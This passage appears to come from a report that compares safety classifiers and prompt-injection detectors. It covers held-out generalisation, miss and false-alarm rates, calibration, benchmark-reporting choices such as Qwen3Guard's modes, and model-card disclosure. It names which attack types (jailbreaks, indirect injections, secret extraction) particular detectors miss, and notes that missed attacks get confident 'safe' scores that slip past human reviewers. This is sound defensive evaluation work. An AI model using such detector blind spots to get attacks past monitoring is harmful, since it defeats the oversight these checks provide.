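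Fomin's datasets contain many such shortcuts. With two similar datasets merged, six of the resulting 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in those eleven the dataset alone determines the label. Fomin also trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each item came from. It was right 96.6% of the time on a processed version of the language model's activity and 89.1% on the raw activity that the main probes used. Guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

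This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that it caused the drop. The gap also appears in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and averages 12.5 points of accuracy across five of them. When Fomin deleted 14 features that behaved like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap. Some of the loss must come from unfamiliarity, because holding out a dataset can also remove most examples of one kind of attack from training. Either way, the cross-validation score a user sees is too high.

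It is hard to predict how much a classifier's score will drop on unseen data. The Llama-based probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in one collection and 42.8% in another. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of them. An average over held-out datasets can therefore hide a complete failure on one of them.

The best threshold also varied widely across held-out datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73, so a developer who fixes one in advance may lose performance in a way that AUC does not measure. The held-out test was also slightly too easy, because 10.5% of its items, all harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset.

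### Released detectors on the same datasets

Fomin also ran four released classifiers on these datasets. Fomin did not retrain them, and some of the datasets may have been in their training data, so this was not a held-out test. The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack the classifiers caught and the percentage of harmless prompts they flagged. Indirect injections are instructions hidden in material the AI system reads, such as a document or an email.

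| Prompts | Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Protect AI v2 | Deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 73.6 | 96.6 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 8.0 | over 99.9 |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 82.4 |

Deepset's detector catches nearly all attacks because it flags almost every input, including harmless ones. The other three each detect one or two kinds of attack well and the rest poorly, which often reflects what their developers built them for.

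### Protect AI's detector: 1.000 and 0.000

The largest reported drop is for Protect AI's detector. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report that it scored an F1 of 1.000 on a set of 50 items and 0.000 on the 200 items of JBB-Behaviors. They present this as evidence that the detector had memorised public data.

JBB-Behaviors, the JailbreakBench set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, is outside the detector's claimed use. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector of prompt injections in English and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request for something harmful is not an injection either. Fomin's figure of 0.0% for harmful requests is consistent with these limits, and the same detector caught every attempt to extract secrets. The difference between those two results is not necessarily a sign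 that the detector memorised anything.

The F1 of zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues describe it as the highest F1 over a sweep of thresholds. On a set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, so the highest F1 from a complete sweep must be at least 0.667. The detector's AUC on the same items was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing. The perfect score is weak evidence too, because a detector that errs on 5% of items would still get all 50 items right about one time in thirteen.

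Neves and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, GuardNet. GuardNet scored 0.92 on the 50 items and 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, where it flagged 53% of the harmless requests. Flagging every request in JBB-Behaviors would have scored only slightly lower.

The 8.0% that Fomin measured on indirect injections is a more serious problem for Protect AI, because these attacks do fall within the card's description. Fomin had to convert conversations to plain text for this test, which may have hurt the detector's performance.

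To its credit, Protect AI published its own held-out result. Its card reports 99.93% accuracy on the usual evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, so the error rate rose from 0.07% to 4.75%. The precision and recall on the held-out prompts imply that the detector missed about one attack in 400 and flagged about 9% of the safe prompts. The card doesn't name the held-out datasets, so readers can't tell how closely they resemble the training data.

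### Which way the errors go

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can make opposite mistakes. To measure this, Hu built the benchmark in *Safety-Flag* by taking about 200 items, half harmful and half safe, from each of seven existing benchmarks. It compares four dedicated safety classifiers with six general chatbots prompted to do the same job. Hu left one of the seven sets out of the averages because it covers everyday morality, which such classifiers are not meant to judge.

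| Classifier | Safe items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Average of six chatbots | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

Llama Guard 3 was right on 80% of items and Aegis on 82%, but they made different kinds of errors. Llama Guard 3 missed about seven harmful items for every safe one it flagged, while Aegis made the two errors almost equally often. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

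Which of them is best depends on the traffic. Hu weighs the two errors with a formula in which p is the share of messages that are harmful and k is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × k × miss rate

If missed harmful messages and false alarms count equally, ShieldGemma's weighted error is 0.043 and WildGuard's is 0.131 when 1% of messages are harmful. When half are harmful, the figures are 0.270 and 0.120, respectively. A benchmark in which half the messages are harmful, like Hu's, therefore favours WildGuard, although most services see a far smaller share of harmful messages.

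Hu found that a model's tendency to over-flag or under-flag is fairly stable, but most of the evidence comes from the chatbots, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of safe items, and OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful ones. Neither random variation nor the removal of any one benchmark changed these tendencies. Rewording the instructions preserved the direction of the tendency in 11 of 12 tests. Swapping the order of the two answer options reversed it in 4 of 12, so for some chatbots the tendency comes partly from favoring one option.

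### Confident mistakes

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the messages it rates as 90% likely to be harmful should be harmful. Hu's table reports calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. By this measure, the dedicated classifiers were better calibrated than the average chatbot.

An average over all messages can hide very poor calibration on attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Protect AI's detector and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the safe prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed on other datasets. In one test, a Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone, an almost total failure. The dataset had 60 attacks and 778 safe documents. Because attacks made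 up only 7% of the items, the error on them added only about 0.06 to the overall figure.

Across all the datasets, Biswas's detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 99% of being safe. This limits the common safeguard of having people check the cases a classifier is unsure about, because the missed attacks would seldom reach a reviewer. In Hu's tests of chatbots, sending reviewers the half of the items with the lowest confidence cut the error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%.

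### Do the studies agree on a ranking?

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. Because the data was already public, the study compares the classifiers on a large common test but does not measure how they handle unseen material. It shares four classifiers with Young, and it tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, while Young tested the 8-billion-parameter version. The false-alarm rates for Harsh and colleagues are derived from their published precision and recall. Young's figures for safe prompts also count unreadable output as an error.

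| Classifier | Harmful flagged (Young) | Harmful flagged (Harsh) | Errors on safe prompts (Young) | Safe flagged (Harsh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 82.0% | 84.0% | 8.8% | 46.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 73.8% | 8.2% | 33.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 68.8% | 12.0% | 25.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 44.8% | 77.3% | 10.2% | 31.2% |

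Four of the five classifiers rank in the same order by recall in both studies. The fifth, Nemotron, ranks last in one and second in the other. The way Young ran Nemotron may partly explain the difference, since 13.6% of its responses in Young's study were ordinary chatbot answers instead of labels.

Harsh and colleagues rank classifiers by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. This puts Qwen3Guard first, although it flagged almost half of the safe samples and would rank fifth by accuracy. Its rank also depends on how a study treats its third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting that label as safe would cut the model's recall from 84.0% to 46.7% and its false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%, moving it from first place to tenth.

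The false-alarm rates in this study are probably higher than they would be on ordinary chatbot traffic. All the safe samples come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and an automated toxicity scorer labelled them. Harsh and colleagues called a sample unsafe if it scored above 0.5. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 91% to 24%. Many samples are therefore near the boundary, and some of the "false alarms" are debatable.

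Llama Guard 3 8B's score varied widely with the test. It caught 21.8% of harmful prompts in Young's study and 65.5% in Hu's. In Fomin's, it caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. About 700 of Young's 800 harmful public prompts were jailbreaks, which would account for most of the difference between these figures. In both Young's and Hu's studies, though, it missed far more prompts than it falsely flagged, as did ShieldGemma 9B.

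The studies therefore support some broad distinctions, such as that WildGuard catches more harm than ShieldGemma but also raises more false alarms. They are much less useful for telling apart classifiers of similar quality. WildGuard caught slightly more harm than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B in both large comparisons, but Granite led on Young's new prompts by 46.9% to 41.5%, a lead smaller than the margin of error.

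## How do releases choose their baselines, metrics and settings?

The developer's choice of rival models, data, settings or metric can decide which model ranks first in a published comparison. Some developers state their choices, so readers can recalculate the results with different ones. Others omit a setting, and some make mistakes, including mistakes that hurt their own models' scores. Readers can seldom tell from scores alone why a developer made a choice, so one that favors the developer's own model is not evidence of bad faith.

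### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, tested both modes on seven sets of English prompts. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the 8-billion-parameter version and its closest rival.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
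|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average in one mode | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Qwen's published average is 90.0 because it uses the score from the better mode on each benchmark. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard would score below PolyGuard. The whole gain over strict mode comes from ToxicChat (13.9 points) and OpenAI Moderation (12.5 points), which together raise the seven-benchmark average by 3.8 points. The two smaller versions have published averages of 88.1 and 89.3, also above PolyGuard's, but neither scores above 86.2 in a single mode.

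On English answers, the 4-billion-parameter version still leads in strict mode. It averages 83.6, almost the same as its published 83.7, while the best rival, WildGuard, averages 79.9.

Qwen discloses in a note under each table that the average uses the better mode, and underlines the scores it included. But the caption to the chart of average scores on the report's first page doesn't mention modes.

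Qwen also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the "controversial" label, which averaged 85.8 on the same seven prompt sets. The matching version with the label averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode, and 89.4 when Qwen used the better mode for each set. The label therefore helps only users who know which mode suits them. A company with a clear policy may well know, but it has to choose before seeing the results, whereas Qwen chose afterwards.

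### When two benchmarks disagree about harm

Qwen switches modes because benchmarks label prompts under different policies. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), OpenAI Moderation has eight categories of harm, all concerning sexual content, hate, violence, harassment or self-harm. Aegis, an NVIDIA dataset, has thirteen, including illegal weapons, drugs, criminal planning, personal data and profanity. A request for help buying cocaine is harmful under Aegis but fits none of OpenAI's categories, so flagging it counts as correct on Aegis and as a false positive on OpenAI Moderation.

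Suppose that, of 1,000 prompts, 200 are harmful under both a narrow and a broad policy, and another 100 are harmful only under the broad one. The table shows how three classifiers would score if each followed its policy without error.

| Classifier | F1, narrow labels | F1, broad labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the narrow policy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Follows the broad policy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
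| Can follow either, scored in its better mode | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three classifiers apply their policies perfectly, but the third scores ten points higher than the others because it can change policy. Real classifiers show the same pattern. In Qwen's tests, WildGuard scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. Qwen attributes the difference to WildGuard's policy, which matches Aegis well but is too strict for OpenAI Moderation.

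Benchmarks differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label answers. Qwen suggests that some label borderline prompts safe, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others label them unsafe. This would explain why switching modes raises the averages a lot for prompts but only a little for answers.

Developers have to decide how to treat doubtful cases even within one dataset. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports that 3,840 of its 29,048 human-labelled examples had "Needs Caution" as the majority label. Its developers trained a permissive classifier and counted these as safe, which makes 52% of the examples unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would raise that to 65%.

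What counts as a violation also depends on the setting of the conversation. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *GuardSet-X* benchmark from more than 150 published safety policies, and they point out that a privacy violation means something different on social media than in a personnel department. Readers therefore can't learn much from a classifier's "privacy" score without knowing whose rules the labels follow.

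### Rivals with only one setting

Qwen gave its own classifier two settings and each of its seven rivals one, although some of those rivals could have been adjusted too. For example, Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local language use, turns the probability of that token into a score. Anyone can then move the threshold, or calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

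HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so a classifier can't raise false alarms there, and a lower threshold can only help its score. In Qwen's table, Google's ShieldGemma-9B has an F1 score of 60.6 on HarmBench, which means it caught about 43% of the prompts. A lower threshold would have raised that score, though it might have worsened the model's results on ToxicChat.

Kang and colleagues decided against metrics that cover all thresholds because several commercial services in their comparison return only a verdict, without a score, and because the researchers saw no clear evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated. The missing scores are a real obstacle, but calibration matters less because a precision–recall curve uses only the order of the scores.

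A simpler remedy is to fix one setting in advance. *Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation, uses the same threshold for every dataset. Among the thresholds that flag at most 1% of safe items, it chooses the one with the highest F1. It sets this limit on the grounds that users of such detectors start to ignore alerts above roughly that rate. It also calculates the threshold each dataset would need for the same false-alarm rate, which shows where the common threshold fits badly. For Qwen3Guard, the equivalent would be choosing strict or loose mode before testing and keeping it throughout.

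### Tests that the developer built

Qwen's averages include two of its own test sets. One of them, Think, contains reasoning traces and answers that Qwen's annotators labelled by hand. Think is useful because older benchmarks don't cover a chatbot's written reasoning, and the team has published the data. In strict mode, leaving Think out of the average reduces the 4-billion-parameter version's lead over WildGuard on English answers from 3.7 points to 2.2.

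The other set, PolST, has a much larger effect. It covers politically sensitive topics in Chinese, and Qwen describes it as in-house. Qwen3Guard 8B scores 88.6 on its prompts in strict mode, while the rivals score between 5.7 and 48.3. Because 862 of the 1,412 prompts are harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would score 75.8, higher than any rival. The rivals' low scores may reflect different definitions of politically harmful content as much as poor detection.

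PolST is one of three sets in the average for Chinese prompts, on which Qwen3Guard 8B leads PolyGuard by 85.1 to 68.4. Excluding PolST narrows the lead to 83.4 to 78.5 if Qwen3Guard may switch modes. In strict mode alone, Qwen3Guard falls just behind, at 78.0 to PolyGuard's 78.5. Qwen lists the scores for each set separately, so readers can recalculate the average without PolST.

### Averaging by category or by question

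In their report on Skywork's second-generation reward models, Liu and colleagues depart from the standard way of averaging JudgeBench scores, in what looks like an error. The benchmark, which Wang used to check Skywork's flagship for overfitting, has four categories of unequal size. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) weight every question equally (a micro-average). Liu and colleagues weight every category equally (a macro-average) and don't mention the change in their description of the benchmark. The table compares the flagship with OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

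| | Questions | Skywork flagship | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 89.3% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 42 | 85.7% | 100% |
| Average by category (macro) | | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| Average by question (micro) | | 81.7% | 80.9% |

The two models swap places because the macro-average gives a coding question 3.7 times as much weight as a knowledge question. By the official method, the flagship got 286 questions right and o3-mini got 283, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Skywork's method ranked the company's own model behind o3-mini, so it seems unlikely that Skywork chose the method to make its model look better.

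Although Skywork averaged every model in its table the same way, the change can still mislead readers. Anyone who compares its 83.4% with the 80.9% on JudgeBench's leaderboard will see a lead of 2.5 points instead of 0.8. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang first describes the result as a rise from 80% to 83%, then says he later discovered the difference in averaging. His own run of the flagship gave 82% by the official method.

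Qwen's report also contains an error that puts its own model at a disadvantage. The 4-billion-parameter model's strict score on WildGuardTest is 85.6 in the main table but 88.4 in a later table, although its other strict scores on prompts are the same in both. Using the higher figure would raise the published average from 89.3 to 89.7.

### Recall or F1

The winner often changes when a comparison uses recall instead of F1. Kang and colleagues list both F1 and recall for 19 classifiers in 12 areas, from social media to law. The same classifier has the highest F1 and the highest recall in only three areas.

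On the legal examples, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 has the highest recall, 86.6%, but ranks sixth by F1, with 62.2. Its precision was therefore about 49%, so more than half of what it flagged was safe. If the examples are evenly split between safe and unsafe, as the benchmark's design intends, the classifier flagged about nine in ten of the safe ones, and it would have had a higher F1 if it had flagged everything.

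Kang and colleagues also handle modes differently from Qwen. They give the permissive and defensive versions of NVIDIA's older Aegis classifier separate rows. In finance, the defensive version scores 75.4 and the permissive one 48.2. Separate rows show how much the score depends on the setting and avoid crediting one product with the better results of both versions.

### OpenAI's modest headline

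In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that read a written policy and judge a message against it. OpenAI's technical report on the pair, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), opens its results with scores of 46.3% and 43.6%. Few releases would lead with scores this low, but the test is unusually strict because the classifier receives several policies at once and gets credit only if its verdict is right under all of them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

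Outsiders can't repeat this test because the data is internal. Every model in the comparison comes from OpenAI. The smaller classifier beats its much larger gpt-5-thinking by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. OpenAI reports neither the number of test items nor a margin of error.

The report is more open about weaknesses. It acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, although it doesn't include one in its comparisons. It also reports that both new classifiers score lower on ToxicChat (79.3 and 79.9) than gpt-5-thinking (81.0).

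The policy text is another setting that can affect these public scores. OpenAI used its internal policies for its own moderation dataset and wrote a short prompt adapted from some of them for ToxicChat. Fitting the policy to the benchmark resembles Qwen's choice of mode, and it suits a product meant to follow the customer's policy. But the report doesn't include the wording, so readers can't tell how much the scores depend on it.

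### A comparison made with one of the competitors

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared fifteen models "in partnership with NVIDIA", which made four of them. Its *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* states the partnership at the top and says that Artificial Analysis conducted the analysis independently. It doesn't explain what NVIDIA contributed or whether NVIDIA influenced the choice of tests.

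The design has several safeguards against favouring the partner. The three test sets don't include NVIDIA's own Aegis data. NVIDIA's modes with and without written reasoning appear in separate rows, and the article prints the prompt text for every model that needed one. It reports recall and the share of safe content allowed alongside F1. The headline figure is a macro-average, which gives the three datasets equal weight so that ToxicChat's 5,083 prompts don't outweigh XSTest's 450. XSTest contains safe prompts with alarming words, and unsafe ones for contrast. Macro-averaging is reasonable here, and the article explains the choice.

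The setup still differed somewhat between the partner's models and the rest. NVIDIA's models ran with their built-in or documented instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard need a user-supplied policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each type of model and kept it the same on all three datasets. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories that Google advertises, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges in the article that this made the task broader. A better policy might have raised these scores, and readers can check this because the text is public.

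The methodology doesn't state whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as safe or unsafe. According to Qwen's figures, that choice changes the 8-billion-parameter model's ToxicChat score by 13.9 points, and so changes an average over three datasets by 4.6 points. The omission is probably an oversight in an otherwise open comparison.

A partner's involvement is a reason to check such details, but a release that includes no comparison with rivals may be less useful to a buyer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the company's own card for one of the four models, reports results on more than a dozen benchmarks but doesn't compare them with any rival's.

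### Two small releases built on Qwen3Guard

ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard* is a version of Qwen3Guard 8B with further training. Its card compares it with six other classifiers on twelve sets of harmful prompts and reports an average recall of 91.6%, against 85.9% for Qwen3Guard. The card gives no F1 scores and doesn't state which mode Qwen3Guard used.

The card also reports results on eleven harmless datasets as evidence that the extra recall doesn't bring false alarms, and DARWIN-Guard scores 100% on all of them. But these datasets are mostly school-style questions (such as GSM8K's arithmetic problems), reading exercises and news items, so a classifier that flagged every prompt containing the word "kill" could also pass. The six rival models average between 98.9% and 100%, so the test barely distinguishes between models.

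The card could have used harder safe prompts, such as the 250 in XSTest, but it uses only that benchmark's harmful prompts. Results for another NVIDIA classifier show how much this can matter. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, reports an F1 of 0.89 on WildGuardMix, but the same classifier flagged 26% of XSTest's safe prompts and 67% of the prompts in ORBench, which look harmful but aren't. The page lists the threshold, the test software and any contamination warning next to each score.

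ZJU-Safety's table also omits PolyGuard and WildGuard, the two strongest rivals on English prompts in Qwen's report. It includes Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4. Using an outdated safety classifier as a baseline is a problem only if its successor is stronger, which isn't always the case. In Qwen's tests, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 on English prompts, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3, so leaving it out probably doesn't make DARWIN-Guard look better.

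Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* takes nearly the opposite approach to metrics. The card gives precision, recall, false-alarm rate and F1 on seven benchmarks, and notes the one where F1 fell. It compares Halo only with Qwen3Guard 4B, the model Halo started from. Average F1 rose from 85.8 to 86.5, with the largest gain on Aegis, from 72.4 to 76.7. The figures imply that Halo caught 32 more of the 582 harmful prompts in Aegis with no extra false alarms, which is a real improvement over the baseline as Astroware ran it.

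The card doesn't state which mode the baseline used, but most of the baseline's scores are within a point of Qwen's published scores for loose mode. For the same model in strict mode, Qwen reports an F1 of 90.8 on Aegis, which requires a recall of at least 83%, compared with Halo's 63%. A user who wanted to catch more of what Aegis counts as harmful would have gained far more by switching the original model to strict mode than by installing Halo.

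## What do model cards disclose, and what do they leave out?

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card so that users could learn what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it might fail. Their outline has nine sections. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), these cover the training data, the test data and the reasons for choosing it, and any decision thresholds.

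A card that followed this outline would settle many doubts about a release's data and settings. Several groups have checked how many real cards follow it, and their results range from nearly all to nearly none, largely because they looked at different models and counted different things.

### Popular models and the rest

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found documentation for 21,902 models on Hugging Face, or 39.62% of those it examined. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, or 99.6%. Documentation may have become more common between the two counts, but the second also excludes the many models that few people use.

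Two counts from 2026 show how much the results depend on which models are included. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked which models on the hub name a training dataset in their metadata, the machine-readable part of a model's page. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) looked only at models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool that turns a model's page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model.

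| Models counted | Number | Share that name a training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the hub | 1,922,385 | 7% |
| More than 100 downloads | 97,940 | 39% |
| More than 100 downloads, tagged "text classification" | 1,266 | 57% |

The last row is the closest match to the releases discussed here because Skywork's reward models carry the text-classification tag, although the tag also covers ordinary sentiment and topic classifiers. In that group, 36% of the lists included technical limitations and 13% included a safety-risk assessment, compared with 17% and 10% for all 97,940 models. Naming a dataset is also an easy standard to meet, because the list may be incomplete and the data may not be public.

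### Counting words

Chae and colleagues also looked for safety content in the cards. They report that 376 of the 500 models (75.2%) have "safety-specific fields". They measured the content by searching for keywords in twelve risk categories from a US government framework. Information security appeared most often, in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256 and bias in 183.

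The published keyword list suggests that fewer than half of the hub's most popular models have cards that discuss weapons of mass destruction. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards that category, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security, so a card that mentions "strong coding capabilities" is counted in both. Advice on setting up a Python environment counts as environmental impact, and a mention of synthetic training data counts as obscene or abusive content. But the sentence "This classifier misses half of all jailbreaks" contains none of the keywords, so it would not count towards any category.

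A keyword count measures only whether a card mentions a topic. It would especially overstate disclosure for safety classifiers, because a card that merely lists the classifier's labels, such as hate, violence, weapons and privacy, would match several categories even if it reported no error rates.

Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and don't describe the tests, the failures or the conditions under which safety gets worse. They don't report how many cards this applies to. They also found that cards rarely disclose in any standard way when another model has generated the training data or judged the answers. This matters for reward models because many learn from comparisons made by a language model.

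Erfan and colleagues also found fields that were filled in but uninformative. The description field contained text in 99.99% of their lists, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) had anything beyond placeholder text. The tool probably missed some of the missing content. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is unlikely given that the hub's own template asks for one.

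### Reading the cards

Human readers can avoid these errors, but they can cover fewer cards. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the 500 most-downloaded sentiment analysis models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people read every card and marked each of 39 items from Hugging Face's template as complete, partial or missing, with the final mark decided by majority.

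| Item | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 59% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |

About 74% gave no information about evaluation. For 23% of the models, the readers could not work out what the outputs meant, because the models returned names like "Label0" and "Label1" without a key. A safety classifier with this defect would be useless until its user worked out which label meant "harmful".

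The sections of model cards that are filled in least are among those readers want most. In user studies by Hugging Face, "Bias, Risks and Limitations" ranked second among the sections that readers look at first, but writers found it the hardest to complete. Developers can copy training settings from a file, but they have to look for a model's failures before they can describe them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports much fuller disclosure. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. These figures include superficial mentions, which were common for safety and bias. The cards span many types and sizes of model, so the percentages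 aren't estimates for Hugging Face as a whole.

Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names across the documents they studied, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. A program that looks for a heading called "Limitations" will miss limitations that appear under another name, which is another reason to distrust automated counts.

### Is a popular model better documented?

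Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and its documentation, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many keywords, while Qwen's contained few. Qwen's models made up 19.2% of the sample, so one company's habits had a large effect on the totals.

Kadasi and colleagues, by contrast, report a rank correlation of 0.62 between downloads and card completeness. The two results are compatible. In the sentiment study, the top 100 models had over 99.99% of all downloads, so most of the 500 were barely used, and many of those had poor cards. Chae and colleagues compared only models that were among the most popular on the entire hub. Downloads may help separate maintained models from abandoned ones, but they don't help in choosing between two well-known models.

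A full card doesn't indicate a better model either. In the sentiment study, completeness had a correlation of at most 0.23 with measured performance.

### Do the reported scores hold up?

*Model Hubs and Beyond* found that about 88% of the models it tested did worse than their model cards reported. Kadasi and colleagues ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and compared the results with whatever score each card reported. Almost none of the cards specified the test data, so the researchers could not repeat the developers' tests, and the reported scores usually came from unknown datasets. The experiment therefore doesn't show that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance, as the paper claims.

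Classifiers usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, as Fomin's experiments with held-out datasets showed, so an honestly reported score can easily be higher than the same model's score on another dataset. Some of the comparisons were also unfair. The paper's main example of a popular model that performs poorly is a model for German text. It ranked 12th by downloads and 266th on part of the tweet dataset, which is in English.

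Kadasi and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 new Reddit comments, mostly about politics in South Asia and its neighbours. The models' average F1 was 0.41, while the average score on the cards that reported one was 0.74. Sarcasm and slang made the comments hard for people to label too. Human labellers' agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the models' apparent errors are open to dispute. The experiment is good evidence that a card's score can poorly predict performance on new material, but not that the scores were falsely reported. The more basic problem is that about 60% of the cards reported no score, and the rest seldom identified the test well enough for anyone to check it.

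### Can an outsider rerun the test?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem on a much larger scale, combining 101,955 published results from 30 organisations for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from developers, leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions. Grouping them by model, benchmark and metric gave 50,461 entries, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test.

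For most tests, "basic" covers only temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's word choices, and the maximum output length. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries, and maximum output length from 95.6%. Tests of AI agents also need a plan and limits for the run, which no entry supplied. The standard is lenient, since it doesn't require the random seed or the hardware.

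Developers filled in fewer of the basic fields than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where the collection has results from both, developers filled in 0.0% of the fields on average, and outsiders only 16.6%. How the results reached the collection may explain part of the difference. Many outside results come from testing software that records its settings automatically, while a developer may have stated the settings in a technical report that the collection doesn't include.

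These two settings, temperature and output length, matter less for reward models and safety classifiers. An ordinary reward model writes no text, so neither setting affects its score. The number of answers processed at once can change the score, as Interconnects found when it reran RewardBench. For a safety classifier, the important settings are the threshold, the mode and the wording of any policy it receives. Qwen3Guard's results, for example, depended heavily on its mode. Nobody appears to have counted how often cards omit these settings, so the 96.5% is a warning about reporting habits, not an estimate for reward models or classifiers.

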